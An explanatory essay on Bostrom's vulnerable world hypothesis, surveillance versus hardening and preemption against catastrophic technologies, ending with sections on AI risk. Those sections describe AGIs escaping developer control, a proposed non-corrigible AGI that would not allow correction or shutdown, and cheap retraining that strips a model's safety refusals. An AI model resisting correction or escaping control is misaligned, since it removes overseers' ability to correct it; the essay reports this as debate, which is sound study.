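# Threats that only surveillance or preemption could stop

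## What hardening, surveillance and preemption each do

A society can protect itself from an attack by strengthening the targets, intercepting the attack, catching the attackers while they prepare, or ensuring that nobody has the weapon. Most countries do all four at once, and for most dangers the debate is about how to divide the money among them. Some writers on catastrophic risk think that a few possible technologies would be exceptions. In their view, no shelter, vaccine or reserve would do enough good against these technologies, and a society could survive only by watching the people able to carry out an attack or by preventing the capability from coming into existence. Both measures affect many people who intend no harm and give governments powers that are easy to misuse, so it matters a great deal whether such threats exist. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher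 Nick Bostrom, is the best-known version of the argument.

### One attack, stage by stage

Hardening means making targets able to resist or survive an attack. Military planners call it passive defence, a term that IAMD COE, a NATO-accredited centre for air and missile defence, applies to all physical protection of people, installations and equipment that reduces the effects of an air or missile attack. Bunkers, vaccinations, air filters in schools and a year's stored grain are all forms of hardening. None of them requires defenders to know who will attack or when.

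Active defence means detecting an attack already under way and stopping it, as an interceptor missile does. Surveillance means observing people, materials or facilities to find preparations for an attack. It can't stop an attack unless police act on what it finds, and Bostrom's term "preventive policing" covers both the surveillance and the interception. Preemption is used broadly here to mean acting before a dangerous capability exists or before anyone uses it, whether through a ban on research, denial of access to materials, sabotage or force.

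Suppose that a small group wants to start an epidemic with a pathogen that scientists have only recently learned is possible.

| Stage | What happens | What can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers learn that such a pathogen is possible | Preemption: funders or governments keep the research from going ahead |
| Spread of knowledge | The finding reaches people outside the laboratory | Preemption: journals or governments hold back publication |
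| Acquisition of means | The group looks for materials and equipment | Preemption: suppliers refuse unlicensed buyers. Surveillance: someone notices the orders |
| Preparation | The group works in private | Surveillance of people and premises, then arrest |
| Use | The group releases the pathogen | Active defence: health authorities find the outbreak and isolate the first cases |
| Damage | The disease spreads | Hardening: vaccines, clean indoor air and protective equipment cut infections |
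| Recovery | Survivors restore food, power and hospitals | Hardening: stores and spare capacity prepared in advance |

At the discovery stage, there is no attacker to look for, and preemption affects scientists who have done nothing wrong. Surveillance can catch plotters only between when they start gathering what they need and the release. That interval may be a year or an afternoon, depending on the technology. Hardening still works if nobody detects the plot beforehand.

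*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses a coarser division into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes, response keeps it from reaching global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Surveillance and preemption belong to prevention, while hardening serves the other two. A catastrophe has to get through every layer to cause extinction, so the layers' chances of failure multiply. For example, if three independent layers each failed one time in ten, one attempt in a thousand would get through. If response and resilience always failed, one in ten would, even though prevention worked as well as before. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. A threat whose harm nothing could reduce after its release would be an exception,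 because only prevention could protect against it.

### Watching for a pathogen and watching people

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) proposes a similar sequence for pandemics: delay the development and misuse of dangerous agents, build systems that reliably detect threats, and prevent nearly all infections. Delay is preemption, and preventing infections is largely hardening. Detection is harder to classify, because monitoring for a disease is a different job from monitoring for plotters.

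Sewage monitoring can detect an infection, but it cannot find people who are still preparing a release. SecureBio Detection (2026), a group that sequences genetic material from municipal wastewater, reported that its network had picked up a single case of measles in a sewer catchment of more than a million people. The result came after the infection and did not identify the person. The network's best time from taking a sample to alerting a local health partner was seven days, which the group thinks it can reduce to five and, with heavy investment, to three. Such monitoring gives warning to those who run the active defence and to anyone who already has a mask. The number of cases it misses is unknown. The group says it would need to check how many of its catchments had measles that it failed to detect.

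Because wastewater samples mix many people's waste, they are useless for catching plotters but also pose little risk to privacy. Keck, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical considerations of wastewater-based disease surveillance*, put the number at hundreds to millions of people per sample and consider the risk of identifying anyone negligible. The risk grows as the group shrinks. In Rotterdam, according to *Agile, on-demand wastewater surveillance of virus infections*, researchers showed that they could sample a single student house with 220 to 350 residents. They abandoned a plan to sample sites that housed displaced people after local stakeholders objected that a positive result, and the lockdown or quarantine that might follow, could bring residents further stigma and trauma.

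At that scale, a result points to an address. Gitter, Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2025) say in *Turning analysis into action* that present methods do not yield information used to identify individuals, but that sequencing whole human genomes from sewage may become possible. They repeat a warning from the US National Academies about "function creep", in which health data come to be used for other purposes, particularly law enforcement. All the professionals Keck and colleagues asked about sharing sewage data on illegal drugs with the police had concerns. So the distinction between watching an environment and watching people is real, but it depends on how large an area each sample covers and who receives the result.

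### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment starts from the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have followed if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough.

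The early barriers all fail. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every university physics department, but some of the expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would find the answer independently. Denying people materials as common as glass, metal and batteries is hopeless.

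One person could hardly build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But a large population would plausibly include hundreds of people each willing to destroy one city, whether out of hatred or delusion, for extortion, or just to see what happens, and they would not need to know of one another. In Bostrom's "optimistic" ending, many cities are gone, nobody uses electricity or glass, and the authorities enforce the ban on both with informants, raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has declined so far that nobody can assemble a bomb.

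In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that nuclear weapons are hard to build because a particular material is hard to make, not because the energy is expensive. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, while the electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000. The difficulty of making the material protects the world, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be difficult. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a technology that has no such obstacle and is simple, cheap, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern.

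People in the story do find one passive defence, which is to leave the cities. Dispersal is a form of hardening and would save many lives, but it would end urban civilization. Saying that a threat has "no passive defence" therefore rarely means that nothing helps. A more useful notion is the hardening ceiling, the most protection that passive defence can give against a threat without demanding more than society could bear. With easy nukes the ceiling is very low, because a device that costs almost nothing destroys what a million people have built, and no affordable construction programme would change that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same worry about plans to speed up defensive technology, which may be hopeless if some future technologies are far easier to weaponize than to defend against.

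The limit of what hardening can achieve can also change. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous to a society that has fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws. Whether a given microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. A claim that society cannot be hardened against some threat therefore applies only to a particular state of technology and wealth, and it can stop being true.

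### The urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which he attributes to luck rather than care. It also cannot uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

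The vulnerable world hypothesis says, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In the exact version, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is Bostrom's description of the present world order, and it has three features:

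- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something gravely illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
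- Diverse motivations. Many people and states pursue money, power or convenience, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less and had mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change, and he thinks events well short of extinction would be bad enough.

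The definition does not mention hardening, but it implies that hardening would not be enough. If a society could absorb the new capability without unbearable losses, devastation would not be extremely likely and the ball would be grey. Every black ball that works through a deliberate attack must therefore have a low hardening ceiling, at least when it first appears.

### Four types of vulnerability

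A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilization with it. Nuclear weapons that are easy to make are an example. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, the technology might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. It would qualify if they could use that year to make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release.

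In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War and missile launches hard to detect, whichever superpower struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither wanted. In a Type-2b vulnerability, the danger comes from many weak actors, each with an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. This could happen in a world where greenhouse gas emissions led to warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

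In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people with no ill will or bad incentives go ahead with it because they have misjudged the odds. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but expert calculations are sometimes wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

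The case for watching everybody rests almost entirely on Type-1 threats, where the police would have to find a handful of people among millions before those people act. Surveillance adds little in most Type-2b cases, since emissions build up slowly, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and it does no great harm if a few escape. Those cases need states to agree to impose the rules. Type-2a needs such agreement even more plainly, and Bostrom thinks that stronger domestic control could make conflict between states worse. Some Type-1 threats would require both policing and agreement, because with a sufficiently lethal pathogen, one state that declined to police its own population would endanger all the others. Bostrom's general remedies, far stronger preventive policing and global governance, address these two needs. Neither does much for Type-0, where greater caution might help, provided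 that less cautious developers do not follow close behind.

### Temporary and permanent vulnerability

Vulnerabilities can be temporary. In the easy nukes scenario, the world becomes vulnerable when somebody discovers the method. It stops being vulnerable when technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when civilization regresses so far that nobody can produce them. If such protection is impossible and civilization doesn't regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom suggests that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

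Whether a vulnerability is temporary or permanent greatly affects what a government could justify. If it is temporary, surveillance or a ban is needed only until better hardening becomes possible, and a legislature could in principle set an end date. Measures against a permanent vulnerability would have to last as long as the knowledge that makes the threat possible. At the start, when no defence exists, nobody can tell whether one will ever come or how long it will take.

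Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball. He says that proving the vulnerable world hypothesis is not his main purpose, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise even if governance stays as it is, and he treats the two as ends of a continuum. He doubts that anyone could test either in the usual way, since they concern all the technologies that might ever exist. Even someone who invented a cheap way to end civilization would not have shown that the invention was bound to happen.

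## The case for preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom argues for preventive policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. A civilization could therefore escape by restricting technological development. It could also change one of the condition's three features by narrowing the range of human motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, or building effective global governance. Bostrom argues that restricting technology and narrowing motives offer little, and that more limited measures such as secrecy and deterrence do not compensate.

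These four headings cover everything because he defines the hypothesis in terms of black balls, which are technologies that ordinary defences would fail to contain. A reader who expects better defences to be enough therefore disagrees with him about whether black balls exist or how long they stay dangerous, not about the logic.

### The remedies he rejects

A general halt to technological development would be both unachievable and ruinous. Bostrom counts scientific ideas, organizational techniques and even ideologies as technologies, so a halt would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. It could let a country make weapons material with less energy and a smaller plant,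 and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would compensate for that.

Developing protective technology first is a stronger option. Bostrom calls this differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The order of invention matters even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible. If a weapon brings some risk of catastrophe in every month before a defence exists, delaying the weapon by a month removes a month of risk. But planners need some clue to which research is dangerous, and in Bostrom's original metaphor of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. The policy also fails where a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where the attacker keeps the advantage even once both technologies are mature. The period of vulnerability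 then lasts for decades or permanently, even if work on the defence gets a head start of a few years.

Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone, since a single willing user anywhere in the world could cause a catastrophe with some Type-1 technologies. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He sees more hope in Type-2a cases, where the attitudes of a few states decide the outcome. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between two powers that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

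For Type-2b threats, he imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a fraction X of their annual income, but causes civilization to collapse if half the world's people take it. The larger X is, the more people take it, and he thinks half of humanity would do so at a value of perhaps less than 1 per cent. If a great increase in altruism raised this tipping point from 1 per cent to 2, it would avert disaster only where the private gain fell between those two figures. Any technology that offered a larger gain would still bring civilization down.

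Secrecy does not stop other scientists from making the same discovery. A researcher rejected by one journal can submit to a laxer one or post the manuscript on a personal website. Bostrom suspects that the public argument over whether to publish avian flu research drew more attention to the results than publication would have. He concedes that the record is skewed toward failures, because successful suppression might never become known.

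Restricting materials works well against some threats, but not when ordinary industry needs the ingredients in too many places. Deterrence does not stop people who are willing to die or go to prison. He finds it plausible that such people make up more than one in a million of the population, which would be over 8,000 worldwide. One developer's caution does not restrain the others, and no amount of care in laboratories stops somebody who wants to do harm. Better risk assessment reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it, and it may spread dangerous knowledge.

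### Why he wants both

Surveillance backed by the power to intervene is the only remaining measure that could stop a person who knows the method, has the materials and does not fear punishment. It cannot make states agree, so he adds global governance. An effective global authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, or it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated.

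Guarding against a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release would require both preventive policing and global governance, because some states would refuse to police their populations closely enough, perhaps citing constitutional protections for privacy. Bostrom compares such a country, however well run in other respects, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other countries would have reason to complain, and somebody would need the power to make it comply. He thinks that with both capacities in place, the world could withstand most vulnerabilities and research could safely continue.

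His requirements concern effectiveness, not justice. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a superpower dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be sufficient. He also acknowledges that either remedy might backfire, for instance if leaders with great surveillance powers were more prone to foolish decisions about risky technology.

### The High-tech Panopticon

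To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom imagines a system that he names after the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. It works as follows:

1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles.
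2. The tag encrypts sound and video and uploads them continuously. Software interprets them in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing.
3. When the software detects suspicious activity, it passes the feed to a monitoring station that is open day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
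5. If the wearer carries on after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

The system would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human overseers would monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens would view an anonymous clip, and the authorities would receive the full feed only if at least ten of the citizens voted for it. Encryption would not keep messages private, because the cameras could see whatever people typed and read. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers that a government could use such a system for other purposes.

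He also mentions smaller versions, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, or the authorities might merely bar people they weakly suspect from buying the necessary equipment. But he thinks that if easy nukes destroyed a few great cities, a frightened public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

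Whether any version of preventive policing would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from innocent behaviour. Preparations for easy nukes would be hard to tell from ordinary work, since an electrician might handle glass, metal and batteries every day. Bostrom nevertheless finds it plausible that a state making full use of the technology available in 2019 could have dealt with a considerable share of possible Type-1 threats, though he does not say how large.

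### What $140 a year would pay for

The best-known number in the proposal is a condition and not an estimate. Bostrom says that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is correct depends on which GDP one uses. In 2019 there were about 7.7 billion people, so the bill would have come to about $1.08 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives two figures for world output in that year:

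| Measure of world output, 2019 | Total | Share taken by $140 a head |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, at market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | 1.2 per cent |
| Purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries | $140.6 trillion | 0.8 per cent |

The World Bank put the purchasing-power total lower, at $133 trillion, but the share still rounds to 0.8 per cent. The claim therefore holds at purchasing power and narrowly fails at market rates. Neither measure is plainly the right one, because countries buy cameras and computer chips at world prices, which favours market rates, but pay monitoring staff local wages, which favours purchasing power. For the claim to hold at market rates, the cost per person would have had to be about $115 instead of $140, and a difference of that size does not affect the argument. At $140 for each of about 8.3 billion people, the cost would be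 0.9 per cent of the output the IMF projects for 2026, even at market rates, although part of the growth since 2019 is only inflation.

The system would cost poor countries a larger share of their output than the world average. In a country where annual output per head is $700, it would cost a fifth of that output. One unmonitored country could endanger all the others, so richer countries would probably have to pay for poorer ones. That would require the kind of international agreement that Bostrom thinks the world is bad at reaching.

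The $140 a year per head also comes to only 38 cents a day, which has to cover the tag, the data transmission, the analysis of every waking hour, the monitoring stations and the response teams. Costs are falling, as he expected. *From Democracies to Autocracies (2026)* describes a dramatic AI-driven reduction in the money and labour that large-scale surveillance requires. That makes the Panopticon less fanciful than it was in 2019, but it does not show that anybody could run one for $140 a head.

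### Why he thinks it may be too late to wait

Bostrom doubts that it would work to wait until a particular threat appeared before setting up preventive policing or global governance. A government could accept the arguments so far and still prefer to wait.

His main evidence on governance is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Even an agreement that everybody needs takes time to explain, negotiate and put into effect, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. But he acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded.

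A reliable Panopticon for preventive policing would take many years to build, while the warning of a threat might be very short. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a result last week and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, so the system would have to exist already. Bostrom claims this only for some scenarios, and a threat that developed slowly would leave time to build the system.

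If the warning is that short, having cameras in place is not enough. The software must also recognise an activity that nobody considered dangerous a week earlier. Within those few hours, someone would have to explain the method to the operators and adapt the software without letting the explanation leak. Under the timing argument, a government would also have no obvious point at which to end the surveillance. It would have built the system against threats that nobody has yet seen, so a long period without one would be no reason to dismantle it.

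As a compromise, Bostrom suggests developing the capacity for intrusive surveillance and instant interception in advance but using only a little of it at first. He admits that a standby system would do some of the harm of a working one and might make oppression more likely. He quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in homes that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the equipment would be hard to remove and very useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse it. Bostrom calls this a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests that safeguards such as structured transparency might reduce it. A standby system would also be expensive, because billions of people would need to be wearing surveillance tags, or at least have them within reach, before the emergency began.

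He responds to the fear of tyranny by arguing that a well-intentioned system designed in calm times could lower the risk of totalitarian rule, because it could forestall a cruder one that a frightened government throws together in a crisis. Even if the system raised that risk somewhat, he thinks protection against Type-1 threats might justify building it.

This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that refusing to build such a system means never having one. Bostrom thinks societies could drift into near-total surveillance through consumer apps and other conveniences, without deciding to. But the argument holds only if the safeguards survive the crisis. A frightened government would inherit a working network, and it could probably lift the restrictions faster than it could have built a network from nothing. Bostrom concedes in a note that somebody might subvert a well-intentioned project,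 and that even a sound one might inspire copies elsewhere without the same democratic safeguards.

### The dispute over what he recommends

Bostrom argues that protection against black balls is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason carries more weight the likelier the hypothesis is, so that doubling the probability would roughly double the weight. He names several opposing reasons but does not weigh them against this one. Strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and press people into conformity, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

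The policing he has in mind also has a narrow purpose, which is to suppress, with extreme reliability, only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This is in tension with his argument about cost. He expects a $140 Panopticon to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime and so reducing the cost of police, courts and prisons. Those savings depend on the authorities using the tags for everyday law enforcement, which goes well beyond preventing mass killing and, in most countries, includes enforcing laws that many citizens oppose.

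He suggests starting with partial measures, such as better tracking of key biological materials, background checks for staff in certain laboratories and protection for whistleblowers. He adds that these would protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time.

Press coverage in April 2019, when he presented the hypothesis at the TED conference in Vancouver, left out most of this caution. The Next Web (2019) treated his four possible responses as a list of things to do, including the two he considers unpromising, although it noted that he was not endorsing the hypothesis. Futurism described him as "proposing" the surveillance system. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he had told the audience that preventive policing and global governance both carried "huge downsides" and "massive risks", and that he was just pointing out that they might be the only ways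 to survive a black ball.

The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that Bostrom had argued in favour of mass surveillance, but it also printed his reply that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said the paper observes that a general capacity to withstand black balls would require extremely effective policing backed by mass surveillance, as well as ways to resolve the worst failures of international coordination. The article is now dated February 2026, but it places his talk of 17 April in the previous week, and the University of Oxford's page on his paper identifies the conference as TED2019, so the article dates from late April 2019.

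*A remarkable word of warning*, a WORLD commentary on a speech by the investor Peter Thiel, attributes to him a plan to suppress the diversity of human motives, although he had judged that remedy unpromising. On the other side, the astronomer Milan Ćirković says in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that two academic critics, Hobson and Corry, misunderstood him, because the measures he discusses are proportionate to the threat.

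Bostrom is right that he never recommends building the Panopticon, but the rest of what his critics say has a basis in what he wrote. He says his analysis should make people look more favourably on policies that strengthen preventive policing and global governance than they otherwise would. He closes by advising anyone with influence over either to consider that fundamental change there may be the only general protection. This is conditional advocacy, and a reader can accept the condition without wanting the system. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post that goes through the argument premise by premise, tentatively concludes that worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand, partly because a democratic version seems so hard to achieve.

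### Could the rejected remedies work together?

Even if the four headings cover every solution, Bostrom may have overlooked some ways of acting under them, and Ćirković proposes two. Researchers could map the technologies that known physics allows, including unbuilt ones, to identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Governments could also shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising people. Ćirković believes that totalitarianism helps to create the people who would destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after being persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. If he is right, intrusive policing could create more of the people it is meant to stop.

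Ćirković proposes adding deradicalisation and a map of dangerous technologies to the original programme. He hopes deradicalisation would at least provide more time, but his main example comes from a novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. The map would also help people looking for a dangerous technology, a problem with risk assessment that Bostrom had already raised.

Gaining time matters more than Bostrom's argument by elimination allows. He shows that none of the measures he rejects is a general solution by itself, but not that they would fail in combination. He holds the two remedies he keeps, preventive policing and global governance, to a lower standard. Neither is enough alone, so he combines them, and even then he claims only that they would handle most vulnerabilities.

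The other measures could work in sequence. Secrecy might hold back a dangerous method for a year. Control of specialised equipment and checks on laboratory staff might then keep it from most of the people who learned of it, while other scientists developed a vaccine. Bostrom describes part of this sequence when he says that a new black-ball technology may at first be so difficult to use that only certain specialists could misuse it, and that screening them more closely could provide several years to prepare something more lasting. He does not ask whether such a package could make universal surveillance unnecessary. For AI, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a similar question for further research, namely whether light regulation and faster development of defensive technology could together prevent catastrophe.

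Measures used at the same time can also reinforce one another. If four of them each stopped seven attempts in ten, independently, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would get past them all. But they may not be independent. With easy nukes, they all fail because the method is simple and the parts are everywhere. The secret gets out, there is no scarce material to control and no small group of specialists to screen, and no affordable defence is in sight. Even a failure rate of one in a hundred would be far too high where one success could kill billions.

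For a technology like that, the argument by elimination works and leaves only policing, because the example is defined to have all of those properties. Less drastic measures might help against a real technology that lacked even one of them, for instance because it needed a rare ingredient or because a vaccine was two years away.

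## The case for stopping dangerous capabilities before they spread

If a dangerous capability is never developed, there is no need to watch the people who might have used it. Preemption therefore appeals to people who share Bostrom's fear that a new technology could destroy civilization but who dislike universal surveillance. Proposals range from stopping a single way of enriching uranium to stopping all of the most advanced AI research. Advocates disagree about whether to use persuasion, law or sabotage.

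### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the classic case in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would make humans an endangered species. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that scientists would give up certain lines of research so that the dangerous knowledge is never created. Douglas Dixon's profile of him, *Manifest Technology*, describes his proposal more mildly, as a call for wider public discussion that might extend to voluntary relinquishment.

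Joy traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who answered him in *Promise and Peril* (2000). Kurzweil argued that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better response than relinquishment. But delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if it is inevitable. Inevitability is a stronger objection to relinquishment by only one country or profession, since everybody else could carry on. Joy accepted that somebody would have to check on the others. He expected that this would require verification on an unprecedented scale and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

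Bostrom's example of laser isotope separation is much narrower than Joy's three fields, which include a large part of modern medicine and computing. Laser isotope separation is a single industrial process, so anyone checking compliance could ignore nearly the whole population.

Scientists have since relinquished at least one line of work voluntarily. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Researchers had been pursuing some of the basic elements out of curiosity, until many of them published a warning in the journal *Science* in 2024 and publicly abandoned the work. They did not need to be policed, but they could see the danger before anyone had built the organism. They also gave up little money by stopping,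 whereas AI companies would give up a great deal.

### Why obedient AI might not help

AI also differs from Joy's technologies in that it can make discoveries in all of them. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has built artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He thinks the main danger is the power such systems would confer, whoever held it, while most of the debate about them is over whether people could keep control of them.

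His argument begins with quantum mechanics, which helped to produce semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Nobody could have had the benefits without the knowledge that led to the bomb. He concludes that deep understanding of nature is inherently dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful purposes as well as good ones. An ASI that finds helpful truths quickly will therefore also find dangerous truths nearby. If recipes for ruin exist, it might soon uncover some that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.

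Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Nielsen agrees that this has had some success, but he doubts that it can last. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, but withholding dangerous truths requires agreement on which ones to withhold, and armies, open-source developers and idealists will not all accept the same list. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites work in which Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

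An AI that obeys its users doesn't solve the problem either, since some users will want to do harm. Nielsen considers alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended, only a subsidiary goal. He compares it to arm strength in a swimmer, who needs some but would do worse after training nothing else. He even thinks much alignment work has increased the danger. His example is training from human feedback, which made chatbots polite enough to sell and was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT, which helped set off the race towards ASI.

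Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies have always dealt with dangerous inventions as problems arose, and that this time they would have ASI to help them. He grants that this will work well in the short term, but expects it to fail when a discovery comes faster than institutions can adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

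It is less clear how far any of this supports a halt. When asked what people should do instead of alignment work, Nielsen says he wishes he knew. He counts pauses and slowdowns among the useful options, along with better governance and defensive technology. He also somewhat reluctantly favours releasing frontier models openly so that outsiders can test them, which is hard to square with his point about how cheaply anyone can strip out their safeguards. His argument also depends on recipes for ruin existing. He thinks they probably do, but reports that an acquaintance he respects thought it extremely unlikely. It also matters whether the same AI would speed up defensive research more than weapons research.

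### Whether good AI could defend against bad AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, took up a version of that last problem in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as versatile as a human mind. Suppose that careful developers build an AGI that behaves well, and that careless ones later build an AGI that escapes their control. Many people hope that the well-behaved system would protect everyone from the other. Byrnes thinks that in many scenarios it would fail, for several reasons:

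- Attack may be easier than defence. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes this as a "many-to-one" problem, in which the defender has to secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one.
- People may not trust the defender. To hunt for rogue AI across the world, it would need access to networks and facilities that sensible owners would hesitate to open to any software, however well it had behaved so far.
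- It may not have enough resources.
- Some out-of-control systems may be unstoppable once they are running. The defender would then have to keep people from building them, which means acting against developers who have not yet harmed anybody.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers three extreme remedies. Somebody could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. Developers could build a friendly AGI that protects people but is not "corrigible", meaning that it would not let them correct it or switch it off. Or, after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, the survivors could set up a massive defence against all AGIs. He thinks some of this may be technically possible but doubts that anyone will do it, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use it aggressively,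 and small mistakes in carrying out these plans could be disastrous.

Forcible prevention is the only one of these that a government might attempt before a catastrophe and without an AGI of its own, so anyone persuaded by Byrnes has a strong reason to consider it. But his pessimism depends on the balance between attack and defence. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that defensive AI might decisively change that balance in the most important fields. If it did, the world would have less need for pauses and other hard-to-reach agreements. The effect of defensive AI may well differ between software, which a defender can patch, and human bodies.

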